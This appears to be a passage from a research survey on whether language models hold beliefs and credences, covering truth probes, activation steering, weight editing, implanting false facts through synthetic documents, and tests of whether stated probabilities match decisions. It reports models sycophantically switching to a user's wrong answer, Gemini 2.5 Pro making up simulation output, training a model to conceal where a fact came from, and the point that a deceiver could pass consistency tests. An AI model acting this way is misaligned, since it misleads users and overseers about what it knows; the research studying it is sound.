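Two papers from September 2026 show how much the definition can matter. *Can AI systems have free will?* defines beliefs as representations of what things are like, and desires as representations of a state to be achieved or as rankings of such states. It concludes that there are good reasons to attribute both to many AI systems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* finds no strong evidence that these systems have genuine intentionality or the forms of agency people attribute to them. It allows that a model's words might refer to things because of how its internal states correspond to the world, but argues that this would not show the model uses that correspondence intentionally.

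Other disagreements are about facts. Researchers can check whether a model's activations for "bat" differ between the animal and the sports equipment, and whether its internal states correspond to what is true or only to what people commonly write. They can also alter those states to see whether the model's choices change. To test whether an agent keeps pursuing its goal, they can put obstacles in its way.

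## Reading and changing belief-like states inside a model

If a language model takes it to be true that Paris is in France, its activations may distinguish that statement from false ones. Researchers look for this difference with probes, then change the model's activations or weights to test whether the model uses what the probes found.

### How to build a truth probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, started with 1,594 statements like "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false. Their method has four steps:

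1. Feed each statement to the model and record the activations at the final full stop, where attention can have collected information from the whole sentence. Their main model, Llama-3.1-8B, has 32 layers and produces 4,096 numbers for the full stop at each layer.
2. For each layer, fit a classifier to the activations and true-or-false labels of 1,116 statements.
3. Test it on the other 478.
4. Try the same classifier, without refitting it, on statements of other kinds.

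The classifier estimates the probability that a statement is true as

P(true) = σ(w · h)

Here h is the list of activations minus their average, w is a list of weights that the fitting procedure sets, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The probe receives only the activations, not the sentence itself. We can picture h as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions and w as a direction in that space. The further h lies in that direction, the higher the probability the probe gives that the statement is true.

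Researchers often score a probe by the chance that it rates a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A probe that scores near 0 separates the two groups but rates the false statements higher.

The labels come from the researchers, so a probe may learn what people know instead of what the model takes to be true. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues published a method that needs no labels. They put each statement to the model twice, once with "True" after it and once with "False", and looked for a direction that treats the two versions as opposites. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two versions, they should add up to 1. The method chooses the probe that makes this quantity as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

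(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. But the method does not identify which end of the direction means "true". Properties other than truth can satisfy the condition, such as whether a statement is what most people would say.

In 2024 Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that simple changes to the test statements could make such probes fail. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained their probes on ordinary statements, and the probes failed on the same statements with "not" added. Burns's method also performed poorly after simple changes.

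Poulis and colleagues found that this failure occurs in layers 4 to 10. Their probes were almost perfect on ordinary city statements from layer 4 onwards, but in those early layers they scored close to 0 on negated statements, so they rated "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. A probe that had only learned whether a city and a country go together would make this mistake. By the middle layers the probes handled both kinds of statement well. An earlier paper, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), had suggested that success on negation depends more on the model than on the type of probe, and it evidently also depends on the layer.

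### How far truth probes transfer

Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity criterion requires that a single way of reading truth work across subjects. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reported that probes for different tasks mostly pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and that a probe transferred only to tasks whose probes pointed in a similar direction. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on a set of common misconceptions scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on another set of questions, worse than guessing. A probe trained on that second set scored 0.99, so the information was present but in a different direction.

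Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that such failures do not rule out a general direction, because a probe trained on one subject may miss it. They collected five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind did well on the others. They then tested the probes on sycophantic answers. They asked the model science questions, asked again after a user claimed to have a relevant PhD and favour a different answer, and kept the cases in which the model switched to the user's answer. The probes scored only about 0.55 at telling these answers from honest ones. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, including the sycophancy dataset.

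Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specialised truth directions coexist. They call the switched answers lies, which assumes that the model still held its first answer to be true. But a model that defers to an expert might have changed its belief, in which case a truth probe should not flag the new answer.

Probes also get worse as statements become harder to check. Poulis and colleagues wrote statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. Probes had similar trouble with sums that took several steps. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the truth direction in many layers was nearly perpendicular to the one found without the question.

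A model may have no view on whether a statement is true, and a probe with only two labels cannot show this. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added statements about things they had made up, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Standard probes often classified these as true or false with high confidence. The researchers therefore trained a probe with three labels (true, false and neither) that used every word of the statement instead of just the last one. Across 16 models and three subjects (cities, medicines and word meanings), it classified statements more accurately than the two-label probes and transferred better to new subjects. The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, so a low score for truth does not show that a model takes a statement to be false.

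The wording of the statements alone is unlikely to explain how well probes separate true statements from false ones. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), classifiers given only the words did little better than chance on most sets of true and false statements. Probes on activations transferred much better. But wording is a bigger problem when the statements are a model's own answers, because wrong answers may differ from right ones in length or style.

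Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, removed answer length as a clue. They added "True" to half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, added "False" to the rest, and trained the probe to detect whether the added word was correct. Using three small models, they trained their probes on one set of trivia questions and tested them on two others. The scores were 0.68 to 0.74 on one test set and 0.57 to 0.68 on the other. These scores are clearly better than chance, but a user could not rely on such a probe to determine whether a particular answer was right.

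### Information that the model ignores

Even a perfectly accurate probe would not show that the model uses the information the probe reads. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites a 2021 finding by Ravichander and colleagues that probes can accurately read properties a model does not need for its task. In the same year, Elazar and colleagues deleted the information a probe had found and measured how much worse the model performed. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites their finding that a property can be easy to read without being important to the task.

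Sometimes a probe finds the right answer while the model gives the wrong one. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) gave models evidence about what causes what and asked yes-or-no questions about it. When the evidence contradicted common sense, a probe recovered the supported answer about 97 per cent of the time, but the model gave it only about half the time. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe identified the correct value in 74 per cent of the trials where the model had chosen a wrong one, 37 times the chance rate.

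The probe may be computing part of the result itself. If the activations contain the numbers 37 and 15, a probe could learn to add them and report 52 whether or not the model had done the sum. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) considered this possibility and found that probes could read the original numbers almost perfectly in early layers. But it concluded that the probes were most likely refining partial, noisy information the model already had about the result.

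These cases do not show that the model believes the right answer but fails to say it. On the functional definition, a state is a belief only if it affects what the system does. The state might still affect other outputs, such as a plan based on the answer, so an experimenter has to change the state and check more than one response.

### Steering activations

Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs. Ying and colleagues did this with their truth directions in Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 factual questions. For each question they compared the probabilities of the right answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 5 per cent on average. The general direction, which was good for reading truth across subjects, lowered them by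 about 7 per cent. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of the specialised directions, and that the model uses only the specialised ones.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad steered models in the middle of a statement, for example after "The city of Riga is located in", and checked whether this changed the probability of "Latvia" more than that of a random continuation of the same length. On a standardised scale, the effect was 0.44 for the "true" direction from their three-way probe and 0.16 for a common older method. Another older method reached 0.41, although its probe transferred poorly to new subjects. A direction can therefore influence the model without being a general marker of truth, and the reverse is also possible.

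These are weak tests of Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion. They show small changes in the probability of an answer, but a belief that Riga is in Latvia should also affect which flight an agent books.

### Editing weights

Researchers can also change what a model has stored. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues described a way to find where a model's weights store a single fact and overwrite it without further training. Suppose someone edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. If the model believed this, its answers would also place the tower in Italy and direct a tourist in Paris to travel to Rome to see it. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues, who called such consequences ripple effects, found that editing methods often changed the target fact without consistently changing what follows from it.

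In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested a newer editing method, AlphaEdit, on more elaborate false stories. They split each story into single claims, such as "the best temperature for baking a cake is 450°F" (instead of 350°F), and edited each claim into the model. The model often picked up one part of the story or one of its consequences, but did not combine them into a coherent view.

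### Implanting facts with synthetic documents

Slocum and colleagues compared weight editing with system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation, and with training on invented documents. They had another model write 20 persuasive prompts for each false fact and used the most effective one. The training used 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat the fact as true. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages because otherwise the model kept mentioning the fact when it was irrelevant.

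They implanted 24 false facts, mostly one at a time, in Llama-3.3-70B. The facts ranged from plausible, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to a rival league in 2022, to absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They then checked whether each fact affected the model's responses to tasks that did not mention it. For the false baking temperature, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The prompted and trained models regularly used the false temperature in such tasks, but the edited models mostly did not.

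The other two methods, prompting and training, gave different results under pressure. The researchers told the models that they had learned something false and should answer from first principles, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often gave it up, whereas trained models usually defended it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Making a trained reasoning model think for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference. Absurd facts held up less well. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to find the mistakes in a text.

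After either prompting or training, an ordinary truth probe rated most of the implanted facts as true and the real facts they replaced as false, so it would have missed the difference between the two methods. Slocum and colleagues therefore implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained a stricter probe to find any direction that separated false statements from true ones, including on subjects it had not seen. This probe detected most of the false facts. After document training, however, it missed every false fact about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. Detection does not prove that the model disbelieved a fact, because the probe may have responded to quirks of the invented documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

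Training on documents takes a separate run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe any fact placed between special tags in its prompt. Each training document came with its own tagged fact. They then tagged facts the model had never seen, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and asked for outputs such as a travel itinerary. They counted an answer as showing belief only if the model used the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the model did this 9 per cent of the time before training, 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

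They also looked for signs of silent disagreement. Their method translates activations from the middle layers into the words they point towards, and counts words such as "false" and "mistaken". These words were prominent when the original model processed a false fact from the prompt. In the trained model, false facts looked like true ones by this measure. But its belief was less stable than that of models trained on a single fact, because it backed down more often when a user twice told it that it was wrong.

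Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for using the tagged fact without naming its source. After this, more of its answers counted as showing belief, but they warn that the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the tag.

### Competing answers during reasoning

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's states while it was deciding how to answer. They asked it questions such as "What is the capital of France?" and added a false claim, for example that the capital is New York. The model reasoned in writing before giving a final answer.

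To measure how strongly each answer was present, they copied the activations from one point in the reasoning into a separate run of the same model. In that run, the model was completing the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and the copied activations replaced those for "x". If the model went on to talk about Paris, the researchers counted Paris as present at that point. They repeated this for many layers and positions, and defined an answer's belief dominance as the share of points at which it was present. The table gives the median dominance of the true answer minus that of the false one, over 300 questions in each condition.

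| What the prompt adds to the question | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| "New York is a city" | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| the false claim | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| the false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| the false claim, from Encyclopedia Britannica | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| the false claim, and an instruction to trust its own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| the false claim, and an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

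Merely mentioning New York had a small effect compared with claiming it was the capital, and a reliable source had more influence than an unreliable one. This is roughly how a state that responds to evidence should behave. The measure also predicted the final answer, since the difference was usually positive when the model gave the true answer and usually negative when it gave the false one.

To test for causation, the researchers took activations that encoded the answer the model had not chosen and added them at intervals during its reasoning. In Gemma, this shifted the final odds in the expected direction for 85.4 per cent of questions when they strengthened the false answer and 66.7 per cent when they strengthened the true one. The figures for Llama were 75.5 and 83.3 per cent. Chance would give 50 per cent, and unrelated activations had no similar effect. These percentages count any shift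 in the expected direction, however small, so they do not measure how often the model changed its answer. The researchers report that some answers changed even when they kept the written reasoning the same.

The experiment gives good evidence that these internal states help produce the answer, but it is less clear that they are beliefs. The measure detects the concept Paris, not the proposition that Paris is the capital of France, so it would also count a passage saying "not Paris", though such passages were rare. A second task asked what "it" refers to in sentences like "The bee landed on the flower because it wanted pollen." In Gemma, the difference was 0.11 when the model was told to choose the sensible answer and −0.02 when it was told to choose the one that made no sense. Changing the instruction changes the model's goal but gives it no evidence about bees, so a pure measure of belief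 should have stayed about the same. Belief dominance seems to combine what the model takes to be true with what it is preparing to say.

### Propositional interpretability and its critics

David Chalmers has proposed a more ambitious aim, which he calls propositional interpretability. Researchers would work out a system's attitudes to whole propositions, including its beliefs, desires and credences, rather than only which concepts are active in it. He describes an ideal "thought logger" that would record these attitudes as they change. For the garden lunch, the log might include the agent's goal of keeping the guests dry, its credence of 0.8 in rain on Friday, and its belief that the indoor table is free. A truth probe could supply at most part of the second and third entries. It needs a statement to test, so it cannot list the propositions the agent is considering, and it does not detect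 goals.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that internal methods are too fragile to identify beliefs on their own. One reason is that the results depend on which categories researchers look for. Researchers studying a network trained on the board game Othello got very different results when they looked for "black" and "white" squares than when they classified squares relative to the player whose turn it was. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly warned that a probe labelled "true" might be detecting something other than truth.

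Their main objection uses Michael Bratman's distinction between belief and acceptance. To accept something is to treat it as settled for a practical purpose, whether or not one believes it. When setting her budget, a builder may accept that a job will cost the highest figure in the estimate while believing that it will cost less. Acceptance can guide action, apply across subjects and be fairly coherent, so a state could meet much of Herrmann and Levinstein's standard without being a belief. But acceptance varies with what is at stake, whereas belief should change only with the evidence. To tell them apart, we have to watch what a system does as its circumstances change.

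Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to start by studying behaviour while varying the prompts, tools, conversation history and training, and then look inside the model for an explanation. They compare this with research on electric fish, in which biologists discovered how the nervous system filters signals from prey only after watching the fish hunt, because the artificial signals used in earlier experiments resembled communication from other fish.

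Slocum and colleagues' results support much of this objection. The ordinary truth probe gave similar results for prompted and trained models, but the debates showed that the prompted models were mostly going along with what they had been told. Behaviour can also mislead. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded their model for not mentioning the prompt, so its silence about the source was no longer good evidence that it believed the fact, and they had to look at its activations too.

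## Whether a model's stated probabilities match its decisions

Researchers can also test for belief without looking inside a model. They ask the model how likely something is, give it a choice that depends on the answer, and check whether one degree of belief could account for both responses. For example, a model might say the chance of rain is 30 per cent. In a separate conversation, researchers show it the same forecast and ask whether to take an umbrella, adding that a soaking would be five times as bad as carrying an umbrella for nothing. As in the earlier umbrella example, these values make it worth taking the umbrella if the chance of rain is above 1/6. If the model advises leaving it at home, its stated probability does not explain its advice.

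When a model's decision doesn't match its stated probability, the model may be acting on a different credence, or its utilities may differ from the ones we asked it to use. We can't tell which from its choices alone. Researchers have dealt with this either by stating the payoffs in the prompt or by looking for patterns that should appear whatever the model's utilities are.

### Bets, searches and declining to answer

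Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They first checked that the models could bet sensibly. Each model had $100 to bet on a fair coin in a market that put the probability of heads at 0.25. A ticket that pays a dollar on heads then costs 25 cents but is worth 50 cents on average, so betting everything on heads maximises expected winnings. GPT-4o and both Gemini models did this, and only Gemma 2 ever bet on the wrong side.

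The main test used questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The researchers measured each model's confidence, then showed it the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. A model with a confidence of 0.6 should bet on the event if the market's probability is 0.4, but against it if the market's probability is 0.8. No model chose the side its confidence favoured in more than 79 per cent of bets, and the GPT models chose the wrong side more than half the time.

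However, the models mostly kept to the same side of a bet when they were told to maximise a different utility function, with a correlation of about 0.9. Something fairly stable other than their measured confidence was guiding the bets. It could have been a different probability estimate, or just a habit such as backing the market's favourite.

In another test, the models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool if they were unsure. A consistent model should search more often when its confidence is low. Pal and colleagues scored this consistency on a scale from −1 to +1. Most scores were positive but well below +1, and for some models and confidence measures they were close to zero.

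Consistency was also only weakly correlated with calibration, averaging 0.17 across all the tests. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70 per cent of the time when its confidence is 0.7. Two ways of measuring confidence gave almost equally well-calibrated results but different consistency scores. Asking a model to state its confidence as a number gave an average consistency score of 0.36, while asking it the same question repeatedly, to see how often its answer stayed the same, gave 0.61. Pal and colleagues think that the methods may be measuring the wrong thing and that the models may have no fixed confidence to measure.

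Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let models decline to answer. A right answer scored 1, a wrong answer lost λ points, and declining scored 0. If c is the model's confidence, answering has an expected score of c − (1 − c)λ, so the model should answer only if

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 10 points for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least 10/11, or about 0.91. The models hardly ever declined to answer, even when the penalty was 100. On a set of very hard exam questions, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 0.67, and with penalties of 10 or more it made the choice implied by its stated confidence only 26 per cent of the time. Telling models to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference. Scores improved a great deal when the researchers applied the formula themselves to the models'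 stated confidence.

This is good evidence that the stated confidence did not control the decision to answer, but weaker evidence that the models had no belief about whether they were right. Post-training rewards models for answering questions, so a strong tendency to answer may have outweighed an imaginary penalty. A person told that a quiz deducts points for wrong answers may likewise blurt out a guess she knows is probably wrong.

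### Conditions that hold whatever the model wants

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, derived two conditions for when a reported probability could be the belief behind a decision, without assuming what the model values. The conditions concern whether the probability could be the belief of some near-rational agent with some set of utilities. Such an agent tends to choose what it expects to be better, but with some randomness.

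The first requirement is that the report contain everything the agent knows that bears on the outcome. Suppose a model reports a probability of 0.3 that each of 100 patients is ill. It diagnoses 40 of them as ill, and 20 of those 40 are, compared with 10 of the other 60. Illness is more common among the patients it diagnosed, even though it gave every patient the same probability, so it must have used information that it left out of its reports.

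A model that reported random numbers and made random decisions would meet this condition, so the report must also guide action. As the reported probability of illness rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are better if the patient is ill. The researchers proved that if a model meets both conditions, its reports and choices are exactly what some near-rational agent with those beliefs would produce. The proof requires the agent's utilities to depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. If the utilities could also depend on every detail of the patient's record, they could be chosen to fit any behaviour, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

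The study tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four tasks, which covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide, and they gave their probabilities in separate conversations. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition, but most of the failures were small. Adding a model's decision to its reported probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5 per cent on average for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 at high effort, and by 15 per cent for Llama. The second condition held clearly in nine combinations. Six others were consistent with a weaker version of it, and in one, Llama on fever, the choices moved the wrong way.

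Passing both tests would not prove that a report is sincere. A model that always reported half its real credence would pass, because its reports would still contain the same information and rise and fall with its credence. The tests therefore can't distinguish a credence of 0.3 from a credence of 0.6 with different utilities, as in the umbrella example. Yamin and colleagues also note that a sophisticated enough deceiver could pass.

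### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treated belief as a hidden quantity that any single answer may express imperfectly. If a model has a degree of belief about something, we should be able to infer it from some of the model's answers and use it to predict the others.

The study used three kinds of case, with 500 of each. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. One profile described a 70-year-old man with no reported diabetes or high blood pressure. In the second, the model read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and predicted which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

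Each model answered 16 questions about every case, each in a separate conversation. Three asked for the probability, either as a number or as a choice from five options. The other 13 asked for decisions. One was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 described the same decision problem in three ways at four levels of risk. Here is one matched set of three, worked out for a credence of 0.3 and a credence of 0.4 that the patient is ill:

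| Instruction | Credence 0.3 | Credence 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Screen if the probability is at least 33.3% | 0.3 is too low: do not screen | 0.4 is high enough: screen |
| Bet: gain 2 points if the patient is ill, lose 1 if not | 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1: decline | 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2: accept |
| A missed case costs twice as much as a false alarm | not screening costs 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, screening costs 0.7 × 1 = 0.7: do not screen | not screening costs 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, screening costs 0.6 × 1 = 0.6: screen |

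Both the bet and the costs favour acting when 2p > 1 − p, or p > 1/3, where p is the agent's credence. An agent that maximises expected utility should therefore respond to all three instructions the same way. In the other sets, the 2 becomes 4, 9 or 19, which lowers the threshold to 20, 10 or 5 per cent respectively.

The researchers represented the model's degree of belief about a case by a number z between 0 and 1. They assumed that z is the average of the numerical probabilities the model would report for that case. For each decision j, the chance that the model acts (by screening the patient, for example) is given by

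logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z)

where aⱼ = 1 means that the model acts, and logit(x) is the logarithm of the odds, x/(1 − x). The constants αⱼ and βⱼ describe how the model treats that kind of decision and are the same for every case. The model is equally likely to act or not when logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ, so this value of z is its threshold. For example, if β is 2 and α is about 1.39, the threshold is 1/3. The model then acts with probability 0.2 if z is 0.2, and with probability 0.8 if z is 0.5. A larger β makes the switch sharper.

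A single number could encode any pattern of answers if the formula were flexible enough. Smolin and Wilder therefore required β to be positive, so that a higher z always makes action more likely. They also assumed that once z is known, knowing one answer doesn't help predict another. The formula would predict the model's answers badly if they depended on several unrelated considerations.

They estimated the constants from some of the cases and tested the formula on others. For each new case, they inferred z from the three probability answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the probability answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models of the nine scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for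 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Using two hidden numbers instead of one, or more flexible curves, did not noticeably improve the predictions.

The researchers also tested the formula on kinds of question it had not been fitted to. They fitted it to two of the three ways of describing the decisions and predicted answers to the third. They did the same with the three subjects, and then changed both the subject and the description at once. The predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models, accounting for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation, but became considerably less accurate for the weaker ones.

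For the best models, one question is nearly enough to find out what they believe. Inferring z from the single numerical probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power, measured above chance, that came from using all the other answers.

### Framing effects

A framing effect occurs when someone chooses differently because of how a problem is described, even though the outcomes and probabilities are the same. Smolin and Wilder looked for these effects by comparing the probability threshold at which each model acted with the one in its instructions. Weaker models often had different thresholds for equivalent instructions, and many needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same choice when it was described differently. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they examined in detail, had the thresholds closest to the instructed ones, and framing effects largely disappeared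 in the strongest models.

A weaker model's answers may still vary with one underlying quantity. A model that screens patients above a threshold of 0.2 but bets only above 0.5 can rank the patients in the same order for both decisions. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such models have degrees of belief but do not necessarily hold them as probabilities. Risk aversion could also explain a higher threshold for bets, as it could in a person.

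When a model's thresholds match instructions to act at 5, 10, 20 and 33.3 per cent, it is evidently using something like a probability. This helps to answer an objection to the whole method, that the hidden number might measure something other than a degree of belief, such as how unhealthy the patient sounds. Ranking patients by how unhealthy they sound would be enough to put them in a consistent order, but it would not show where in that order a 10 per cent chance of disease began.

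These results are much more favourable than those from the betting and penalty tests, for several possible reasons. Some of the models were newer, every prompt included an instruction to reason before choosing, and no option conflicted with a trained tendency to answer. The formula also allowed a separate threshold for each kind of decision, whereas Pal and colleagues and Wang and colleagues compared choices with the exact payoffs in the prompt. A model whose choices follow its confidence but which misjudges the stakes can therefore do well under the formula and badly when its choices are compared with the payoffs.

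### Beliefs that form during reasoning

A model that reasons before answering may reach different conclusions on different runs. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per subject. The instructions asked how likely the event was but did not ask for a number. They then restarted each model five times from the end of each piece and asked for a probability, which gave 750 answers per model and subject.

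Answers that followed the same reasoning tended to be close together. Typically, about half the variance in the answers to a single case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, and the other half from variation among answers that shared the same reasoning. Answers that followed different reasoning about the same case usually predicted a decision to some extent, but answers that followed the same reasoning as the decision predicted it better.

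The model's weights and the patient's profile were the same throughout, so they do not fully determine the degree of belief, which forms partly as the model writes. An experimenter who takes a probability from one conversation and a decision from another may therefore find a mismatch even if each conversation is internally consistent. This is relevant to whether we should treat the model or an instance of it as the believer, which a later section discusses.

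### Probabilities that do not add up

Credences are supposed to obey the laws of probability as well as guide choices. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of LLaMA-2. They asked for the probabilities of related events, such as rain, cold, and both together on a random day in England. They then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, for example:

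P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

The models' sums often differed from zero in the same way as people's. When a sum had as many plus signs as minus signs, people's errors mostly cancelled out. With one extra plus sign, people's average sum was above zero, and with two extra it was about twice as far above zero. Larger models' sums were closer to zero, but none of the models was fully coherent.

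One explanation of the human pattern is that people have coherent underlying probabilities but report numbers closer to 0.5. Suppose someone's average report is 0.8 times her underlying probability plus 0.1. Underlying probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7 for the three terms above are coherent, but her average reports will be 0.5, 0.26 and 0.66, and the sum will be 0.1 instead of zero. Zhu and Griffiths think something similar may happen in language models. But a model that answered 0.5 to every question would show the same pattern of errors, so the pattern alone is not evidence of coherent underlying probabilities.

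*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses bets to test models' stated probabilities. If someone gives a probability of 0.6 to one team winning a match and 0.5 to the other, she should be willing to pay $1.10 for a pair of tickets that will return exactly $1 between them. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. When the researchers asked for each probability in a separate conversation, they could usually construct a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked for all the probabilities in one conversation, they could construct one in only 10 per cent of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in one of 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

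In a single conversation, a model can read its earlier answers and choose the next one to fit. The improvement therefore shows that these models can apply the rules of probability, but not that they had coherent credences before anyone asked. Yamin and colleagues tested coherence by checking whether a model's probability for a disease equalled the weighted average of its probabilities for patients with and without some further feature. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

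### Updating on evidence

Bayes' rule specifies how a credence should change with new evidence. Suppose the woman with the umbrella has a credence of 0.3 in rain and then sees dark clouds, which she thinks have a probability of 0.8 on rainy days and 0.2 on dry ones. Her new credence should be

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far models depart from Bayes' rule, using a quantity they call the information processing gap. According to Filbry and colleagues, the method compares a model's updated probabilities with those implied by its own starting probabilities and its own estimates of how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis. A gap of zero therefore means that the model's updated probabilities are consistent with its own estimates, whether or not those estimates are accurate.

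Chen and colleagues tried several ways of having models take in evidence. The models made nearly perfect Bayesian updates with some methods but seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb with others, and the rule of thumb often did better on the task. They conclude from this that the models' assumptions about the world were inaccurate. For example, if dark clouds are really only one and a half times as likely on rainy days as on dry ones, the woman's credence should rise to about 0.39. If she had moved only to 0.4, she would have broken Bayes' rule by her own estimates but ended up closer to 0.39 than if she had followed it.

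*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reached a compatible result with biased coins. It found that models broadly updated as they should, and that most of their errors came from poor starting probabilities.

Models update probabilities much more accurately when they reason in writing. Filbry and colleagues invented classes of protein, gave models all the relevant probabilities, and asked them to work out which class a sample belonged to as test results came in. Without written reasoning, the models soon departed far from Bayes' rule, but recent models came close to the exact answer when they could reason in writing. In a harder version that required a computer simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation but made up the output. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and nearly matched the correct probabilities. These results are better evidence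 that models can update correctly than that they normally do, because a model may solve such a problem without believing its premises, as a student can in an exam.

### Whether incoherence rules out belief

People's beliefs are not perfectly coherent either. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (Jessica, 2026), a satirical dialogue on a statistics blog, an audience objects to every word a speaker uses for a model's probabilities, starting with "beliefs". The speaker replies that the beliefs people report also depend on how one asks, often break the laws of probability, and do not always explain their decisions. Requiring perfect coherence for belief would therefore imply that almost nobody has beliefs.

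This reply shows only that incoherence does not rule out belief. A random number generator is also incoherent, and nobody thinks it has beliefs. We attribute beliefs to incoherent people because their beliefs still explain much of what they do, and we need the same kind of evidence to attribute beliefs to a model. Smolin and Wilder's predictions provide some for the most capable models. If no single number can predict a model's answers, attributing a degree of belief to it doesn't help explain them.

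How much incoherence matters also depends on whether we are attributing a precise credence or a functional belief. A model whose probability for rain varies between 0.55 and 0.7 between conversations has no precise credence of 0.62, but it may consistently treat rain as more likely than not. A functional belief can be vague in this way, but a model lacks a stable belief about rain if it treats rain as likely when asked about umbrellas and unlikely when asked about picnics.

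### What single choices leave out

Nearly all these experiments gave the model one decision at a time. The prompt named the uncertain event, supplied the evidence, listed the options and usually stated the goal. The points and penalties were imaginary. Smolin and Wilder say that researchers still need to find out whether beliefs predict behaviour as well in other kinds of task.

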